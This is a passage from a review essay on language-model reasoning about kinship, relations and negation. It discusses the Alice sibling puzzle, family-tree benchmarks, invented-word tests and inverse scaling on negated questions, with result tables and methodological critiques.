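They combined each version with three types of prompt. One simply asked for a solution, another told the model to think carefully and check its work, and the last allowed only the final answer. Each model attempted each combination at least 30 times. They also read responses from the weaker models and marked as wrong those that had reached the right number by faulty reasoning.

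OpenAI's June 2023 release of GPT-4 had a success rate close to 0% on version 3 and close to 100% on version 4 with all three types of prompt. Chance cannot explain this gap, because each rate came from 60 attempts and so has a standard error of at most about 6.5 percentage points. The standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the true success rate and n is the number of attempts.

GPT-4o scored 58.9%, Claude 3 Opus 50.7% and GPT-4 48.0%, averaged over the four versions of the puzzle and the prompts that allowed models to show their working. Every other conventional model in the main comparison scored below 40%, many of them close to zero. Command R+, a large model from Cohere, never solved the puzzle, and its output described one wrong answer as "definitive".

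On version 3, GPT-4 and GPT-4o almost always answered 4 or 5, and mostly gave the wrong answer, 4, which is the number of sisters Alice has. Taking the most common answer from many runs would therefore not have helped. This pattern fits a model that identifies the girls involved but often leaves Alice out of the count.

The temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice of each token is, affects how to read the swings in accuracy between versions. The software raises each token's probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to one. Nezhurina and colleagues set T to 0.1. If a model gave the token leading to the right answer a probability of 60% and its only rival 40%, the software would pick the right one about 98% of the time, since (0.6/0.4)¹⁰ is about 58. A moderate change in these probabilities could therefore turn almost complete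 failure into almost complete success. Nezhurina and colleagues report that other settings did not change the main pattern, but a jump from 0% to 100% does not necessarily mean that the model treated the two versions as very different problems.

The versions also differ in word order. Versions 1 and 4 mention the brothers first, while versions 2 and 3 mention the sisters first, so GPT-4's best and worst results differed in more than the numbers. Order cannot be the whole explanation, because scores also varied widely in a related puzzle that kept the order fixed. In that puzzle, Alice and Bob are sister and brother, Alice has some sisters, Bob has some brothers, and the question is how many brothers Alice has. The answer is Bob's brothers plus Bob. Neither the order nor the numbers should affect the accuracy of a model that has understood the puzzle.

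### What the control questions rule out

A model could fail the puzzle because it cannot add, lacks the concept of a sister, or does not identify Alice as a girl. Nezhurina and colleagues tested these explanations by asking easier questions about the same description of the family, with 60 attempts at each version.

Answering "How many siblings does Alice have?" requires adding her N brothers and M sisters. Models that had almost always failed the original puzzle did well on this question, so they could do the arithmetic and could count both brothers and sisters as siblings. They also did well when asked how many brothers Alice's sister has. The answer is N, because Alice and her sister have the same brothers. Nezhurina and colleagues take success on this question as evidence that models can handle the basic structure of a family.

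That evidence is weaker than it looks, because a model can answer the question about brothers by copying the number of brothers from the text, without considering who is related to whom. Copying the matching number in the original puzzle gives M, the usual wrong answer. A model that always did this would pass the control and fail the puzzle, so passing the control would be little evidence that it understands family relationships.

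The most informative control question is how many girls there are in total. The answer is M + 1, as in the original puzzle, so the model cannot just copy a number. It has to infer from "she" that Alice is a girl and include her in the count. Models generally succeeded, so they could identify all the girls and count them, but they often failed to recognise that these girls were exactly the brother's sisters.

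One of the models in this experiment, NuminaMath-7B, had won a competition for AI systems in July 2024 by solving 29 of 50 olympiad-level mathematics problems. It scored close to zero on all four versions of the Alice puzzle, over 100 attempts at each, but did much better on the controls. Its score on the control asking for the total number of girls varied considerably with the numbers used, so the gap between the puzzle and the controls was not entirely consistent.

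Nezhurina and colleagues infer from the contrast between the puzzle and the controls that models fail to generalise, meaning that they do not reliably recognise the same problem when its details change. The large swings support this, but they also suggest that models do not lack the ability completely, because a model that could never take the brother's point of view would not succeed almost every time on version 4. Claude 3 Opus sometimes reasoned perfectly. Told that Alice had three brothers and three sisters, it imagined a brother called Bob, counted Alice's three sisters, and then wrote that it had not yet counted Alice. The 2024 preprint has "Complete Reasoning Breakdown" in its subtitle, but the more accurate description is in its text, where Nezhurina and colleagues write that the results do not show a total absence of reasoning.

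### Friends, cousins and colleagues

Reasoning models did better. The original puzzle had been public for months when Nezhurina and colleagues tested these models, and it might have been in their training data, so the main comparison used newer versions of the puzzle.

The simplest version replaces siblings with friends. Alice has three male friends and six female friends, who are all friends with one another, and nobody has any other friends. Each of her male friends therefore has seven female friends, Alice and her six female friends. The table compares scores on this puzzle with scores on two tests of advanced school mathematics, AIME 2024 and MATH-500. DeepSeek is a Chinese company. A distilled model is one trained on another model's written reasoning.

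| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | Friends puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | 64.7% | 89.0% | 69.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8% | 97.3% | 58.8% |
| R1-distilled Llama 70B | 70.0% | 94.5% | 53.7% |
| OpenAI o1-mini | 63.6% | 90.0% | 52.9% |
| R1-distilled Llama 8B | 41.7% | 89.1% | 15.0% |
| OpenThoughts3-7B | 69.0% | 90.0% | 7.0% |
| R1-distilled Qwen 32B | 72.6% | 94.3% | 0.3% |

DeepSeek-R1 clearly beat DeepSeek-V3, the conventional model DeepSeek built it from, so training to reason helped. But R1's score depended heavily on which numbers the puzzle contained, and it failed about two in five attempts at a puzzle far easier than the mathematics it could do. Skill at mathematics was a poor predictor of success on these puzzles. The distilled Qwen model and s1.1-32B both started from versions of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 32B. The distilled model did better on both mathematics tests but almost never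 solved the friends puzzle.

A harder version asks about cousins. In one example, Alice has one sister and one brother. Her mother's childless sister has six nephews and nieces, including Alice and her siblings, which leaves three cousins. Her father's brother has five nephews and nieces, including the same three siblings, and two sons of his own, which adds four cousins. Alice and her sister therefore have seven cousins. GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus averaged below 20%. OpenAI's o1-preview solved it on nearly every attempt, while the smaller o1-mini scored close to zero. The R1-distilled Llama 70B ranged from nearly 100% to below 40%, depending on the numbers in the puzzle.

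This puzzle requires more than counting from another person's point of view, so failures on it are harder to interpret. It also relies on more unstated assumptions, such as that the aunt's nephews and nieces don't include any on her husband's side. The success of o1-preview shows that a model could find the intended reading, but a model that failed may have misunderstood the family relationships rather than made the Alice error.

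The last version involves two circles of colleagues, Alice's and Bob's. Everyone in each circle works with everyone else in it, and Matilda belongs to both. Alice has three male and M female colleagues, Bob has one male and two female colleagues, and the question is how many female colleagues Matilda has. Matilda is one of Alice's M female colleagues, so she works with the other M − 1, with Alice, and with the one other woman in Bob's circle, for a total of M + 1.

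OpenAI's o3-mini, released in January 2025, and o1-preview both averaged above 70% across the friends, cousins and colleagues puzzles. On the colleagues puzzle, however, o3-mini's score fell from above 90% when M was 1 to below 10% when M was 6. Nezhurina et al. treat this as further evidence of poor generalisation, since only one number had changed.

But the number may have changed the difficulty too. If Alice has only one female colleague, and the puzzle states that Matilda is a colleague of Alice, that colleague must be Matilda. If Alice has six, a model could easily assume that Matilda is a seventh and answer 8 instead of 7. o1-preview also scored lower when M was 6 than when it was 1. Nezhurina and colleagues have released the models' responses, so anyone could test this explanation by counting how often o3-mini answered 8.

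### Had the models seen the puzzle before?

The Alice puzzle became public in May 2024, and Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet the following month. It solved all four versions of the original puzzle almost every time, and it also succeeded when Bob replaced Alice. But it did badly on the puzzle that involves both Alice and Bob, which Nezhurina and colleagues had not yet released. They suspected that the original puzzle had leaked into the model's training data.

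To see whether leakage could produce this pattern, they fine-tuned the small Llama 3.1 8B on examples of the original puzzle mixed with general instructions. This raised its score on the original from close to zero to close to 100% on most versions. The model also scored high when Bob replaced Alice, but it still did badly on the puzzle with both of them, so it could not transfer what it had learned to a closely related puzzle.

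The experiment shows that leakage can produce the pattern seen in Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but not that leakage caused it there. The puzzle came out only weeks before the model, so it would have had to enter the training data very late. Similar riddles, including Sally's, had been public since 2023 and could have had the same effect. The puzzle with Alice and Bob may also be harder for models for reasons unrelated to leakage. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which came out before the Alice puzzle, also scored differently on the two puzzles, so a difference in scores does not prove that a model has seen one of the puzzles.

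Leakage has become more likely since then because researchers have reprinted these riddles many times, often with the solution. *Enhancing LLM Problem Solving with REAP* (2024), for instance, works through Sally's riddle in detail to demonstrate a prompting method. A correct answer to either riddle from a current model is therefore weak evidence that it can reason about families, though a wrong answer is still informative.

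### How much one puzzle can show

The Alice puzzle does not state that all the children have the same parents. If some are half-siblings, one of Alice's sisters might not be her brother's sister, and M could be correct. This does not excuse Claude 3 Opus's answer, because the model stated that all of Alice's sisters are also her brother's sisters. Counting Alice, he would then have at least M + 1. The friends puzzle removes the ambiguity by stating who is friends with whom, and models still failed it.

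A more serious objection is that the puzzles are all very similar. Helmholtz's *AI study reveals dramatic LLMs reasoning breakdown* (2024), an announcement of the research, concluded that even the best models "fail dramatically" at simple logical questions. One family of puzzles is little evidence for such a broad claim, and Nezhurina and colleagues themselves name the lack of variety as a key limitation.

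GSM-Symbolic (Mirzadeh et al., 2024) also changes details in templates, but its templates come from a large set of school mathematics problems. GPT-4o's scores varied by only about 7 percentage points on this test, compared with 67 on the Alice puzzle. Nezhurina and colleagues suggest that models had already seen many of the school problems in training. The steadier results could also mean that the Alice puzzle exposes a particular weakness in changing perspective, which has much less bearing on other reasoning. The available results do not show which explanation is correct.

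It is also unclear how well people would do. Nezhurina and colleagues call the puzzle easy for adults and arguably even for children, but they don't compare the models with human scores. Piaget's results suggest that it is not easy for young children. Adults would surely do better, but some might answer M if they replied quickly. *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements* (2026) argues that an earlier comparison on simple statements overestimated people and underestimated models. The paper is not about siblings, but it shows why human scores are worth measuring even when a task looks trivial. Human scores would not account for GPT-4's swings between versions of the puzzle unless people's scores varied in the same way.

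The models in these experiments are now old: GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus date from 2023 and 2024, and o3-mini, the newest of the main models tested, dates from January 2025. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, released later in 2025, solved the original puzzle with three brothers and six sisters in one informal trial, but the puzzle was widely available by then. Nobody appears to have published a systematic test of the puzzles on models released in 2026, so the failure rates above may not hold for current models. Old examples still circulate. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, a survey from February 2026, reprints Claude 3 Opus's mistaken answer about four sisters and labels its source only as "LLM".

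## Family-tree problems and relations under invented names

### Deriving a relation that nobody has stated

The Alice puzzle mainly requires one change of perspective. Family-tree problems test composition, which means combining known relations to derive a further one. Suppose a story mentions that Jim is Alice's father and that Alice is Bob's mother. It does not say how Jim and Bob are related, but a reader can work out that Jim is Bob's grandfather. The rule needs a person in the middle, here called z:

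Grandfather(x, y) if there is some z such that Father(x, z) and Parent(z, y).

A two-step problem uses two stated facts, and a three-step problem uses three. For example, a three-step problem might state that Brett is Frank's father, that Frank and Boyd are brothers, and that Boyd has a son called Jim. The first two facts imply that Brett is also Boyd's father, provided the brothers have the same father. Adding the third implies that Brett is Jim's grandfather. Because the second conclusion depends on the first, an early mistake usually makes the final answer wrong.

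A solver with a rule for combining each pair of relations can work through a chain of ten facts the same way as a chain of two. Some of these rules need an exclusion. A daughter of Ann's mother is Ann's sister unless she is Ann, so the condition x ≠ y from the definition of "sibling" applies whenever a chain goes up to a parent and back down to a child.

A computer program can generate any number of these problems. It invents a family, picks two people, works out how they are related and states only the facts that connect them. Because the family is new, a model cannot have memorised the answer, as it could have with the widely reprinted Alice puzzle.

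### Stories about invented families

The example of Brett and Jim comes from *CLUTRR* (Sinha, Sodhani and colleagues, 2019), which set the pattern for later family-tree tests of language models. Its program generates a random family and derives all the relations in it. It then picks one relation as the answer, such as "grandfather", and replaces it with two facts that imply it. It replaces one of those facts with two more in the same way, and continues until the problem is long enough. Crowd workers turned groups of one to three facts into 6,016 short passages, which the program joined into longer stories. In the story about Brett, Frank goes to the park with his father and then phones his brother.

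The problems require care even from people. Crowd workers with limited time were more than 70% accurate on stories with two or three facts, but only 40% to 50% accurate on stories with four to six. Trained annotators with unlimited time solved every problem.

Sinha and colleagues trained several networks on thousands of stories and kept some wordings and some combinations of rules for the test. On stories with two or three facts, BERT named the right relation 37% of the time, and a version with an extra network on top did so 67% of the time. A network given a diagram of who was related to whom, instead of text, scored 100%. All the networks became less accurate as the number of facts rose to ten. But when the test stories reused wordings from the training stories, the networks that read text did about as well as the one given the diagram. Much of the text-reading networks' difficulty therefore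 came from extracting facts from unfamiliar sentences rather than from combining them.

Later researchers have tested general language models on CLUTRR without training them on it. *PBEBench* (2025) reports only small differences between recent open models on these stories, with reasoning models somewhat ahead. OpenAI's two gpt-oss models did best at the medium reasoning setting and worse at the highest, where they more often failed to finish their reasoning and gave no answer.

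### Longer chains and larger families

*PhantomWiki* (Gong, Stankevičiūtė and colleagues, 2025), one of the sources of Yoon and colleagues' negated questions, lets researchers vary the length of the chain and the amount of text separately. Its program invents a population with family trees, friendships, jobs and hobbies, and writes a short encyclopedia-style article about each person. The articles state only close family relations, such as siblings and sons, so finding a nephew takes two steps, from a person to a sibling and from the sibling to a son, while finding a second cousin takes five. A typical question asks for the nephew of the friend of the person whose hobby is birdwatching. A separate logic program works out all the correct answers.

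Because a question can have several answers, Gong and colleagues scored models with F1, which combines precision (the share of the model's answers that are right) and recall (the share of the right answers that it gives):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If somebody has two nephews and a model names one of them and one wrong person, precision, recall and F1 are all 50%. The table gives average F1 scores for prompts that contained every article. "With examples" means that the prompts also contained ten questions with worked solutions.

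| Model | 50 people | 50 people, with examples | 500 people | 500 people, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-distilled Qwen 32B | 42.4% | 52.4% | 18.3% | 19.7% |
| GPT-4o | 27.2% | 50.7% | 16.8% | 41.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 28.5% | 34.6% | 17.4% | 25.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 25.6% | 48.4% | 11.6% | 26.0% |

With 50 people, the models were almost perfect on the easiest questions, but their scores approached zero on questions that needed about 15 steps. A model that has the concept of a nephew can still fail on long chains because errors accumulate. If it took each step correctly 95% of the time, it would complete about 90% of two-step chains but only 46% of 15-step ones, since 0.95¹⁵ is about 0.46. A falling score is therefore not in itself evidence of a formal limit on composition. Scores were lower with 500 people because the models had ten times as many articles to search, although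 the questions came from the same templates.

PhantomWiki is also only partly a test of kinship, because its chains pass through friends and hobbies, and some questions ask for a count. Training experiments suggest that it measures a general skill. In *Learning from Synthetic Data Improves Multi-hop Reasoning*, Kabra, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained small models on PhantomWiki's fictional worlds and found that they became better at multi-step questions about the real world.

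### DeepSeek-R1 and trees of 10, 20 and 40 people

*Are Large Language Models Capable of Deep Relational Reasoning?* (So, Sun and colleagues, June 2025) compared DeepSeek-R1 with two conventional models, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o. The researchers, a different team from the one that built the four-option negation test, listed who was whose father, mother, son and daughter in a family of 10, 20 or 40 people. They then asked each model to find everyone who had a sister, or every grandson, aunt or paternal great-aunt. Each score is an average F1 over 100 families.

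| Relation | R1, 10 people | R1, 20 people | R1, 40 people | GPT-4o, 10 people | GPT-4o, 20 people | GPT-4o, 40 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has a sister | 80.3% | 97.5% | 89.3% | 51.6% | 59.9% | 66.7% |
| Grandson | 77.8% | 92.1% | 0% | 7.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Aunt | 98.0% | 83.2% | 0% | 1.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Paternal great-aunt | 39.0% | 36.7% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

DeepSeek-V3 did slightly better than GPT-4o in most cases but far worse than R1, a reasoning model. The scores of zero for families of 40 people are weak evidence of how well the models handle kinship. For every relation except "has a sister", the model had to return a grid with a 0 or 1 for each pair of people, or 1,600 entries for a family of 40. Grids of the wrong size and answers in an invalid format scored zero, and Sun and colleagues found that R1 often ran out of tokens before it finished. "Has a sister" needs only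 one entry per person, and R1 still scored 89.3% on it.

The printed rule for "has a sister" also appears to be wrong. It says that x has a sister if x is the daughter of a parent who has another daughter, y, which leaves out males. The paper's own example family contains a brother and sister, and the sister has three sons and a daughter. Four males in this family have a sister, but under the printed rule nobody does. The rule should let x be either a son or a daughter. The scoring probably used a correct version, because R1 reached 97.5%, and a model that understood the question normally would have scored badly against the printed rule.

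The rule for paternal great-aunts could have affected the results more. It counts sisters of the father's father and the mother's father, whereas in ordinary English a paternal great-aunt is a sister of either of the father's parents. The one family prompt printed in the paper, about grandsons, doesn't define the relation. If the great-aunt prompt didn't either, R1 could have reasoned correctly and still been marked wrong. That might explain why R1's score was low even with 10 people and hardly changed with 20.

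### The same family in ordinary and invented words

All these tests use ordinary family words, so a model may be relying on how those words usually go together. For example, a parent's sister is called an aunt in many texts. In *The Concrete-Arbitrary Gap* (2026), the philosopher Thomas Pashby tested whether models could solve the same problems without the familiar words. Pashby generated 500 small families and described each in two ways.

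In one problem, Ben is Eric's parent, Julia and Ben are siblings, and Julia is female. The model is asked how Julia is related to Eric, and the answer is "aunt". The version with invented words first defines nuk(x, y) as "x is a parent of y" and wug(x, y) as "x and y are siblings". It then states nuk(Ben, Eric) and wug(Julia, Ben) and asks the same question. The meanings of the invented words change between problems, so "wug" means "parent" in another one, but every prompt defines them, so the model never has to guess.

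Pashby tested three models on a computer with one graphics card, and Alibaba's much larger Qwen3.8-Max through its online service. The first three columns of figures in the table show results for answers without visible reasoning. The last two show results with a reasoning budget of 512 tokens, which limits how much a model can write before it answers.

| Model | Ordinary words | Invented words | Gap | Ordinary words, 512 tokens | Invented words, 512 tokens |
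|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8 27B | 64.6% | 29.0% | 35.6 points | 83.6% | 84.8% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 96.8% | 70.2% | 26.6 points | 99.8% | 98.6% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 98.2% | 86.2% | 12.0 points | 99.6% | 99.8% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 98.4% | 93.0% | 5.4 points | 96.8% | 95.4% |

Chance cannot explain the gaps. Gemma 4 26B solved 135 problems in ordinary words but not in invented words, and two the other way around. If the wording made no difference, these counts should be about equal. Even for Qwen3.8-Max, they were 32 and five. But most of Qwen3.8-Max's gap came from the 66 problems about great-aunts and great-uncles. On the other 434, it solved 428 in ordinary words and 422 in invented words, a difference that could be due to chance.

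In one problem, Adam is married to Kevin, and Iris is Kevin's parent, so Adam is Iris's son-in-law. All four models got this right in ordinary words. When the problem used invented words, all four got it wrong, and three answered "husband", which is Adam's relation to Kevin. Pashby chose the problem as an illustration, so it does not show how common this mistake was.

### Room to reason, and a list of answers

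At 512 tokens, the gap between ordinary and invented words almost disappeared in the three local models, mostly because they did much better with invented words. The comparison with the no-reasoning figures is not exact for Qwen3.8 27B and Gemma 4 26B. In Pashby's first run with reasoning switched off, about 40% of their answers still contained several lines of text, so he ran them again with a 16-token limit and stricter instructions. Their gaps in the first run were 32.4 and 15.4 points, respectively.

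With a reasoning budget of 32 tokens, all four models did worse on invented words than they had with reasoning off. They probably ran out of tokens before they had finished, though Pashby's records are not enough to confirm this.

In a second experiment, he added irrelevant relatives to the families and varied the answer format for two of the models, with reasoning off. Some prompts let the models answer with any family word. Others listed the 15 permitted answers, or gave each permitted answer a letter and asked for the letter.

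| Model and answer format | Ordinary words | Invented words |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B, no list | 92.0% | 56.4% |
| Gemma 4 31B, list | 95.6% | 91.6% |
| Gemma 4 31B, letters | 99.4% | 99.0% |
| Qwen3.8 27B, no list | 61.2% | 49.6% |
| Qwen3.8 27B, list | 78.8% | 88.6% |
| Qwen3.8 27B, letters | 87.2% | 89.0% |

Listing the 15 possible answers in the prompt nearly removed Gemma's gap and reversed Qwen's. The list contained no information about the family or the meanings of the invented words, and guessing from it would be right about 7% of the time. A model that could not combine the invented relations would not reach 91.6%. In this experiment at least, Gemma could usually combine the relations but often failed to produce the right family word unless it appeared in the prompt.

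### What the matched pairs leave open

Both versions in each pair have the same family, people's names, question, relation meanings and correct answer, so a difference in accuracy cannot come from one version having a harder family or a rarer answer. But the versions differ in more than vocabulary. The invented version is longer, uses a bracket notation in which the order of the names matters, may list the facts in a different order, and requires the model to look up each definition before using it. Any of these could lower accuracy, so Pashby attributes the gap to the whole presentation.

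A third version could separate some of these causes. It would keep the brackets and definitions but use real words, as in parent(Ben, Eric), with a line explaining that this means Ben is a parent of Eric. If models did as well on this version as on ordinary sentences, the unfamiliar words would be the cause of the failures. If they did as badly as on the invented version, the cause would be the notation or the added length.

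The smaller Qwen model gave one of the permitted answers to 394 of the 500 problems in ordinary words but only 253 of those in invented words. Pashby marked all other answers wrong, including "grandchild", which may come from working out the generations correctly but not the person's sex. Among the permitted answers, 82.0% were right in ordinary words and 57.3% in invented words. This gap of about 25 points is not a corrected version of the 35.6-point gap across all problems, because the two percentages cover different sets of problems. The other three models gave a permitted answer at least 98% of the time, so answers outside the permitted set do not explain their gaps.

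### Invented names with familiar relations

Pashby replaced the words for relations and kept ordinary names for the people. Replacing the names instead seems to do much less harm. In *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026) gave 11 open models two facts about three people, for example that Alice has a daughter Beth and Beth has a daughter Carol, and asked about a relation that followed. The larger models answered reliably, even when random three-letter strings replaced the names. This makes sense because models learn from ordinary text, which constantly introduces unfamiliar people and describes how they are related, but seldom introduces a new word for "parent" and then relies on it. These models were older than Pashby's, so the two results are not a controlled comparison.

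In *Assessing the Relational Abilities of Large Language Models and Large Reasoning Models*, a study from Ghent University, Raemaekers, Finn and De Houwer (2025) used invented names on a much larger scale, with no family words. They wrote 1,364 yes-or-no problems and made ten copies of each with different names, for a total of 13,640. Most of the problems use ordinary relation words to connect nonsense syllables. In a typical problem, COR is the same as WUG and WUG is different from LOM, and the model must answer whether COR is the same as LOM. The researchers tested two conventional Llama models and OpenAI's two gpt-oss reasoning models.

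| Relation | Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 3.1 405B | gpt-oss 20B | gpt-oss 120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than, less than | 100% | 99.6% | 99.6% | 100% |
| Before, after | 99.3% | 99.2% | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| Contains, is part of | 92.6% | 98.6% | 86.8% | 98.6% |
| Same, different | 70.6% | 83.2% | 99.3% | 99.8% |
| Same, opposite | 55.2% | 61.3% | 91.1% | 93.6% |

All four models were almost perfect on "more than" and "before", so the nonsense names clearly did not prevent them from reasoning. Familiar relation words did not guarantee success either. On "opposite", the Llama models scored not far above the 50% expected from guessing, and their accuracy fell from nearly perfect with one statement to chance with five.

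The difference may lie in what each relation requires a model to remember. If A is more than B and B is more than C, then A is more than C, and the same holds for longer chains. Each "opposite" reverses the result, so two make "same" and three make "opposite" again, and a model has to keep track of which it has reached. Double negation requires something similar. The gpt-oss models probably did better because they could work through the statements before answering. When Raemaekers and colleagues shuffled the statements, most scores changed by less than ten points, so the models were not simply relying on the statements being in order.

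Results were much weaker on the study's analogy questions, but some of those questions were faulty. If A is more than B and B is more than C, the expected answer was that A is to B as B is to C. Raemaekers and colleagues acknowledge that a model could reasonably disagree, since A might exceed B by five and B exceed C by twenty. They did not test people on the same problems. In an earlier study with a similar but much shorter test, adults scored 80% to 90% on sameness, opposition, comparison and time, and about 65% on analogies.

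### Finding the person and writing the formula

A model can identify the structure of a phrase such as "Amber's parent's friend" but fail to work out who the person is. Evelo, Fowlie and Paperno (2026), in *Language Models Can Resolve Reference Compositionally, But It's Not Their Native Strength*, tested the two abilities separately with the Personal Relation Task. The prompt lists who is whose friend, enemy, parent or child in a group of six people. In one version, the model has to name the person, here Felicia. In the other, it has to write a formula showing the phrase's structure, here friend(parent(amber)). Philosophers call the person the phrase's "reference" and the way the phrase picks out that person its "sense".

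Both versions also came in a form with arbitrary letters, where Felicia became "q" and the formula became x(k(h)). Five models, including GPT-4.1 and o3-mini, each answered 1,280 questions with phrases containing two to five relations. Thirty-two people answered questions with two relations. The table gives averages calculated from the paper's detailed results.

| Task | People, two relations | Models, two relations | Models, five relations |
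|---|---|---|---|
| Name the person, ordinary words | 84.4% | 96.5% | 86.5% |
| Name the person, letters | 81.3% | 84.0% | 55.8% |
| Write the formula, ordinary words | 89.1% | 97.8% | 95.8% |
| Write the formula, letters | 53.1% | 93.8% | 91.5% |

The models were good at writing formulas of any length, whether the phrase used ordinary words or arbitrary letters. With ordinary words, this requires only rearranging the phrase and adding brackets, so it is weak evidence that the models understood the phrase. They had serious difficulty only in finding a person when the phrase used letters, and this difficulty grew quickly with the length of the phrase. With letters, people showed the opposite pattern: they found formulas very hard to write but could find the person almost as well as before.

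Evelo and colleagues suggest that people learn what words refer to by dealing with the world, while models learn only from text. A simpler explanation is that the letters add steps. When a fact gives Amber's parent as a letter, the model must work out whom the letter stands for before it can look up that person's friend, and a longer phrase requires more of these conversions. Qwen 2.5 32B's score fell from 87.5% with two relations to 25.0% with five, while the score of DeepSeek's version, trained on R1's reasoning, fell only from 85.0% to 77.5%. Training on written reasoning gave that version no contact with the world, so lack of contact cannot be the whole reason for the original model's failure.

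The human results are less precise than the models' because each figure rests on 64 answers, with a standard error of about four to six percentage points. Participants also chose people from a menu but had to type the formulas. Still, the drop from 89.1% to 53.1% is too large to dismiss, and it suggests that unfamiliar symbols can make a task much harder even for people who understand what a friend and a parent are.

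### A missing concept or unfamiliar words?

Three of Pashby's four models solved 97% to 98% of his ordinary problems without visible reasoning, which a model with no concept of kinship could not have done. Their errors with invented words are better explained by difficulty in using what they know. If the concept were missing, neither a few hundred tokens of reasoning nor a list of answers would supply it. This fits the view that the models have the ability but something interferes with it, although here the obstacle is an extra step of interpretation rather than a competing answer such as "Madrid".

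The evidence is weaker on what the models have learned. They may have learned general rules about parents and siblings, which they can apply once they have interpreted the definitions. Or they may have learned thousands of connections between English words, such as the one from "parent's sister" to "aunt", and need to translate "nuk" and "wug" into English before they can use those connections. Pashby's results are compatible with both explanations. He told models not to translate the invented words into familiar ones, but they did so anyway.

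One way to tell the two apart would be to define relations for which English has no word and ask for answers in the invented vocabulary, so that a model would have to work from the definitions. For example, a prompt could define one word for an older sibling of one's mother and another for a younger sibling of one's father, then ask which applies. The model would also need enough tokens to reason, since it might otherwise run out, as R1 did with the families of 40, and fail for that reason alone.

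## How results change with model size

In Pashby's test, the largest model lost the least accuracy when invented words replaced familiar family words. This was expected, since language models usually improve as developers add weights, training text and computing power. But early studies of size and negation found that larger models gave more wrong answers than smaller ones on some tests, a pattern researchers call inverse scaling.

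### A beagle is not a type of dog

*Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes a contest that offered cash prizes for tasks on which larger models did worse. It drew 99 entries, and 11 won prizes. One winner, NeQA, has 300 two-option questions, made by adding "not" after "is" in questions from an existing quiz. In one, a model had to complete "A beagle is not a type of" with either "dog" or "pigeon". People who checked a sample agreed with the official answers 98% of the time, so the odd wording did not confuse them.

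The organisers measured size by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Small models scored about 50%, the same as guessing. Beyond roughly 10²² operations, several series of models fell below 50%, including OpenAI's GPT-3, DeepMind's Gopher and all the Anthropic models in the contest. The larger models were apparently answering the question as if the "not" were missing.

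McKenzie and colleagues call the plain question a distractor task, an easier task that a model can mistake for the real one. On their account, small models can do neither task, and larger ones learn the easier task first, which lowers their scores. If a still larger model learned the real task, its score would rise again, giving a U-shaped curve.

Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) looked for that recovery in Google's PaLM models in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*. The largest PaLM had 540 billion weights and used about five times the training compute of the largest contest models. As model size increased, performance fell and then rose on six of the 11 tasks, including NeQA. But even the best PaLM model scored close to chance on NeQA, and McKenzie and colleagues note that the largest still did worse than the smallest. When Wei and colleagues added one worked example with its reasoning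 to the prompt, accuracy on NeQA rose steadily with size.

### How more knowledge can lower the score

In *Beyond Positive Scaling* (2023), Zhang, Yasunaga and colleagues, a team that included the two people who had entered NeQA in the contest, split the task into answering the plain question and applying the negation. A simplified model with two options shows why this matters. Let q be a model's accuracy on the plain question, and n the chance that it applies the negation by switching to the other option. It can be right about the negated question in two ways. Either it knows the plain answer and switches, or it gets the plain answer wrong and fails to switch:

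accuracy on the negated question = qn + (1 − q)(1 − n)

The following numbers are only an illustration. Suppose a model rarely applies the negation, so that n = 0.1. Raising q from 0.6 to 0.9 then lowers the score from 0.42 to 0.18. If n = 0.9, the same gain in knowledge raises the score from 0.58 to 0.82. Rearranging the formula makes the pattern easier to see:

accuracy on the negated question = ½ + 2(q − ½)(n − ½)

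A model that guesses on the plain question (q = ½) scores 50% on the negated one, whatever n is. As the model's knowledge improves and q rises, the score moves away from 50%, down if n is below ½ and up if n is above ½. The score can therefore fall while n stays constant or even rises slowly, so inverse scaling on NeQA does not show that larger models were worse at negation than smaller ones.

Zhang and colleagues use the same formula but let both quantities grow with scale. In their simulation, accuracy on plain questions rises in a straight line from 50% to 100%. Accuracy at understanding negation follows a sigmoid, staying near 50% at first, then climbing quickly and levelling off near 100%. They convert this second accuracy to n by treating 50% as never applying the negation and 100% as always applying it. The combined score dips while only accuracy on plain questions is growing and recovers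 once n passes one half.

They also measured the two parts in real models. To test negation, they gave a model pairs such as "Child wants love" and "Child does not want love" and asked whether the sentences were the same or different. The table covers four models from a GPT-3 series that OpenAI had trained further on human preferences. The predictions come from putting the two measured accuracies into the formula.

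| Model | Plain questions | Telling the sentences apart | Predicted score on negated questions | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| curie | 51% | 50% | 49% | 48% |
| davinci | 88% | 51% | 14% | 31% |
| davinci-v2 | 94% | 95% | 85% | 56% |
| davinci-v3 | 95% | 99% | 93% | 71% |

The formula gets the direction right, which is all that Zhang and colleagues claim for it, but it exaggerates both the fall and the recovery. Davinci-v2 could answer the plain questions and distinguish a sentence from its negation, yet it got only 56% of the negated questions right. Making that distinction is evidently not enough for a model to change its answer. The sigmoid also fits some of the data only loosely. The original GPT-3 models, from smallest to largest, distinguished the sentences 49%, 50%, 22% and 53% of the time.

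### Three curves from one test

Whether NeQA scores rose or fell with model size depended on the prompt. Zhang and colleagues gave the four original GPT-3 models the negated question alone, the question with a hint to choose the wrong answer to the un-negated version, or the question with worked examples that first answered the un-negated version and then switched to the other answer.

| Prompt | ada (smallest) | babbage | curie | davinci (largest) |
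|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 54% | 54% | 36% | 33% |
| With a hint | 55% | 47% | 35% | 51% |
| With worked examples | 48% | 48% | 53% | 65% |

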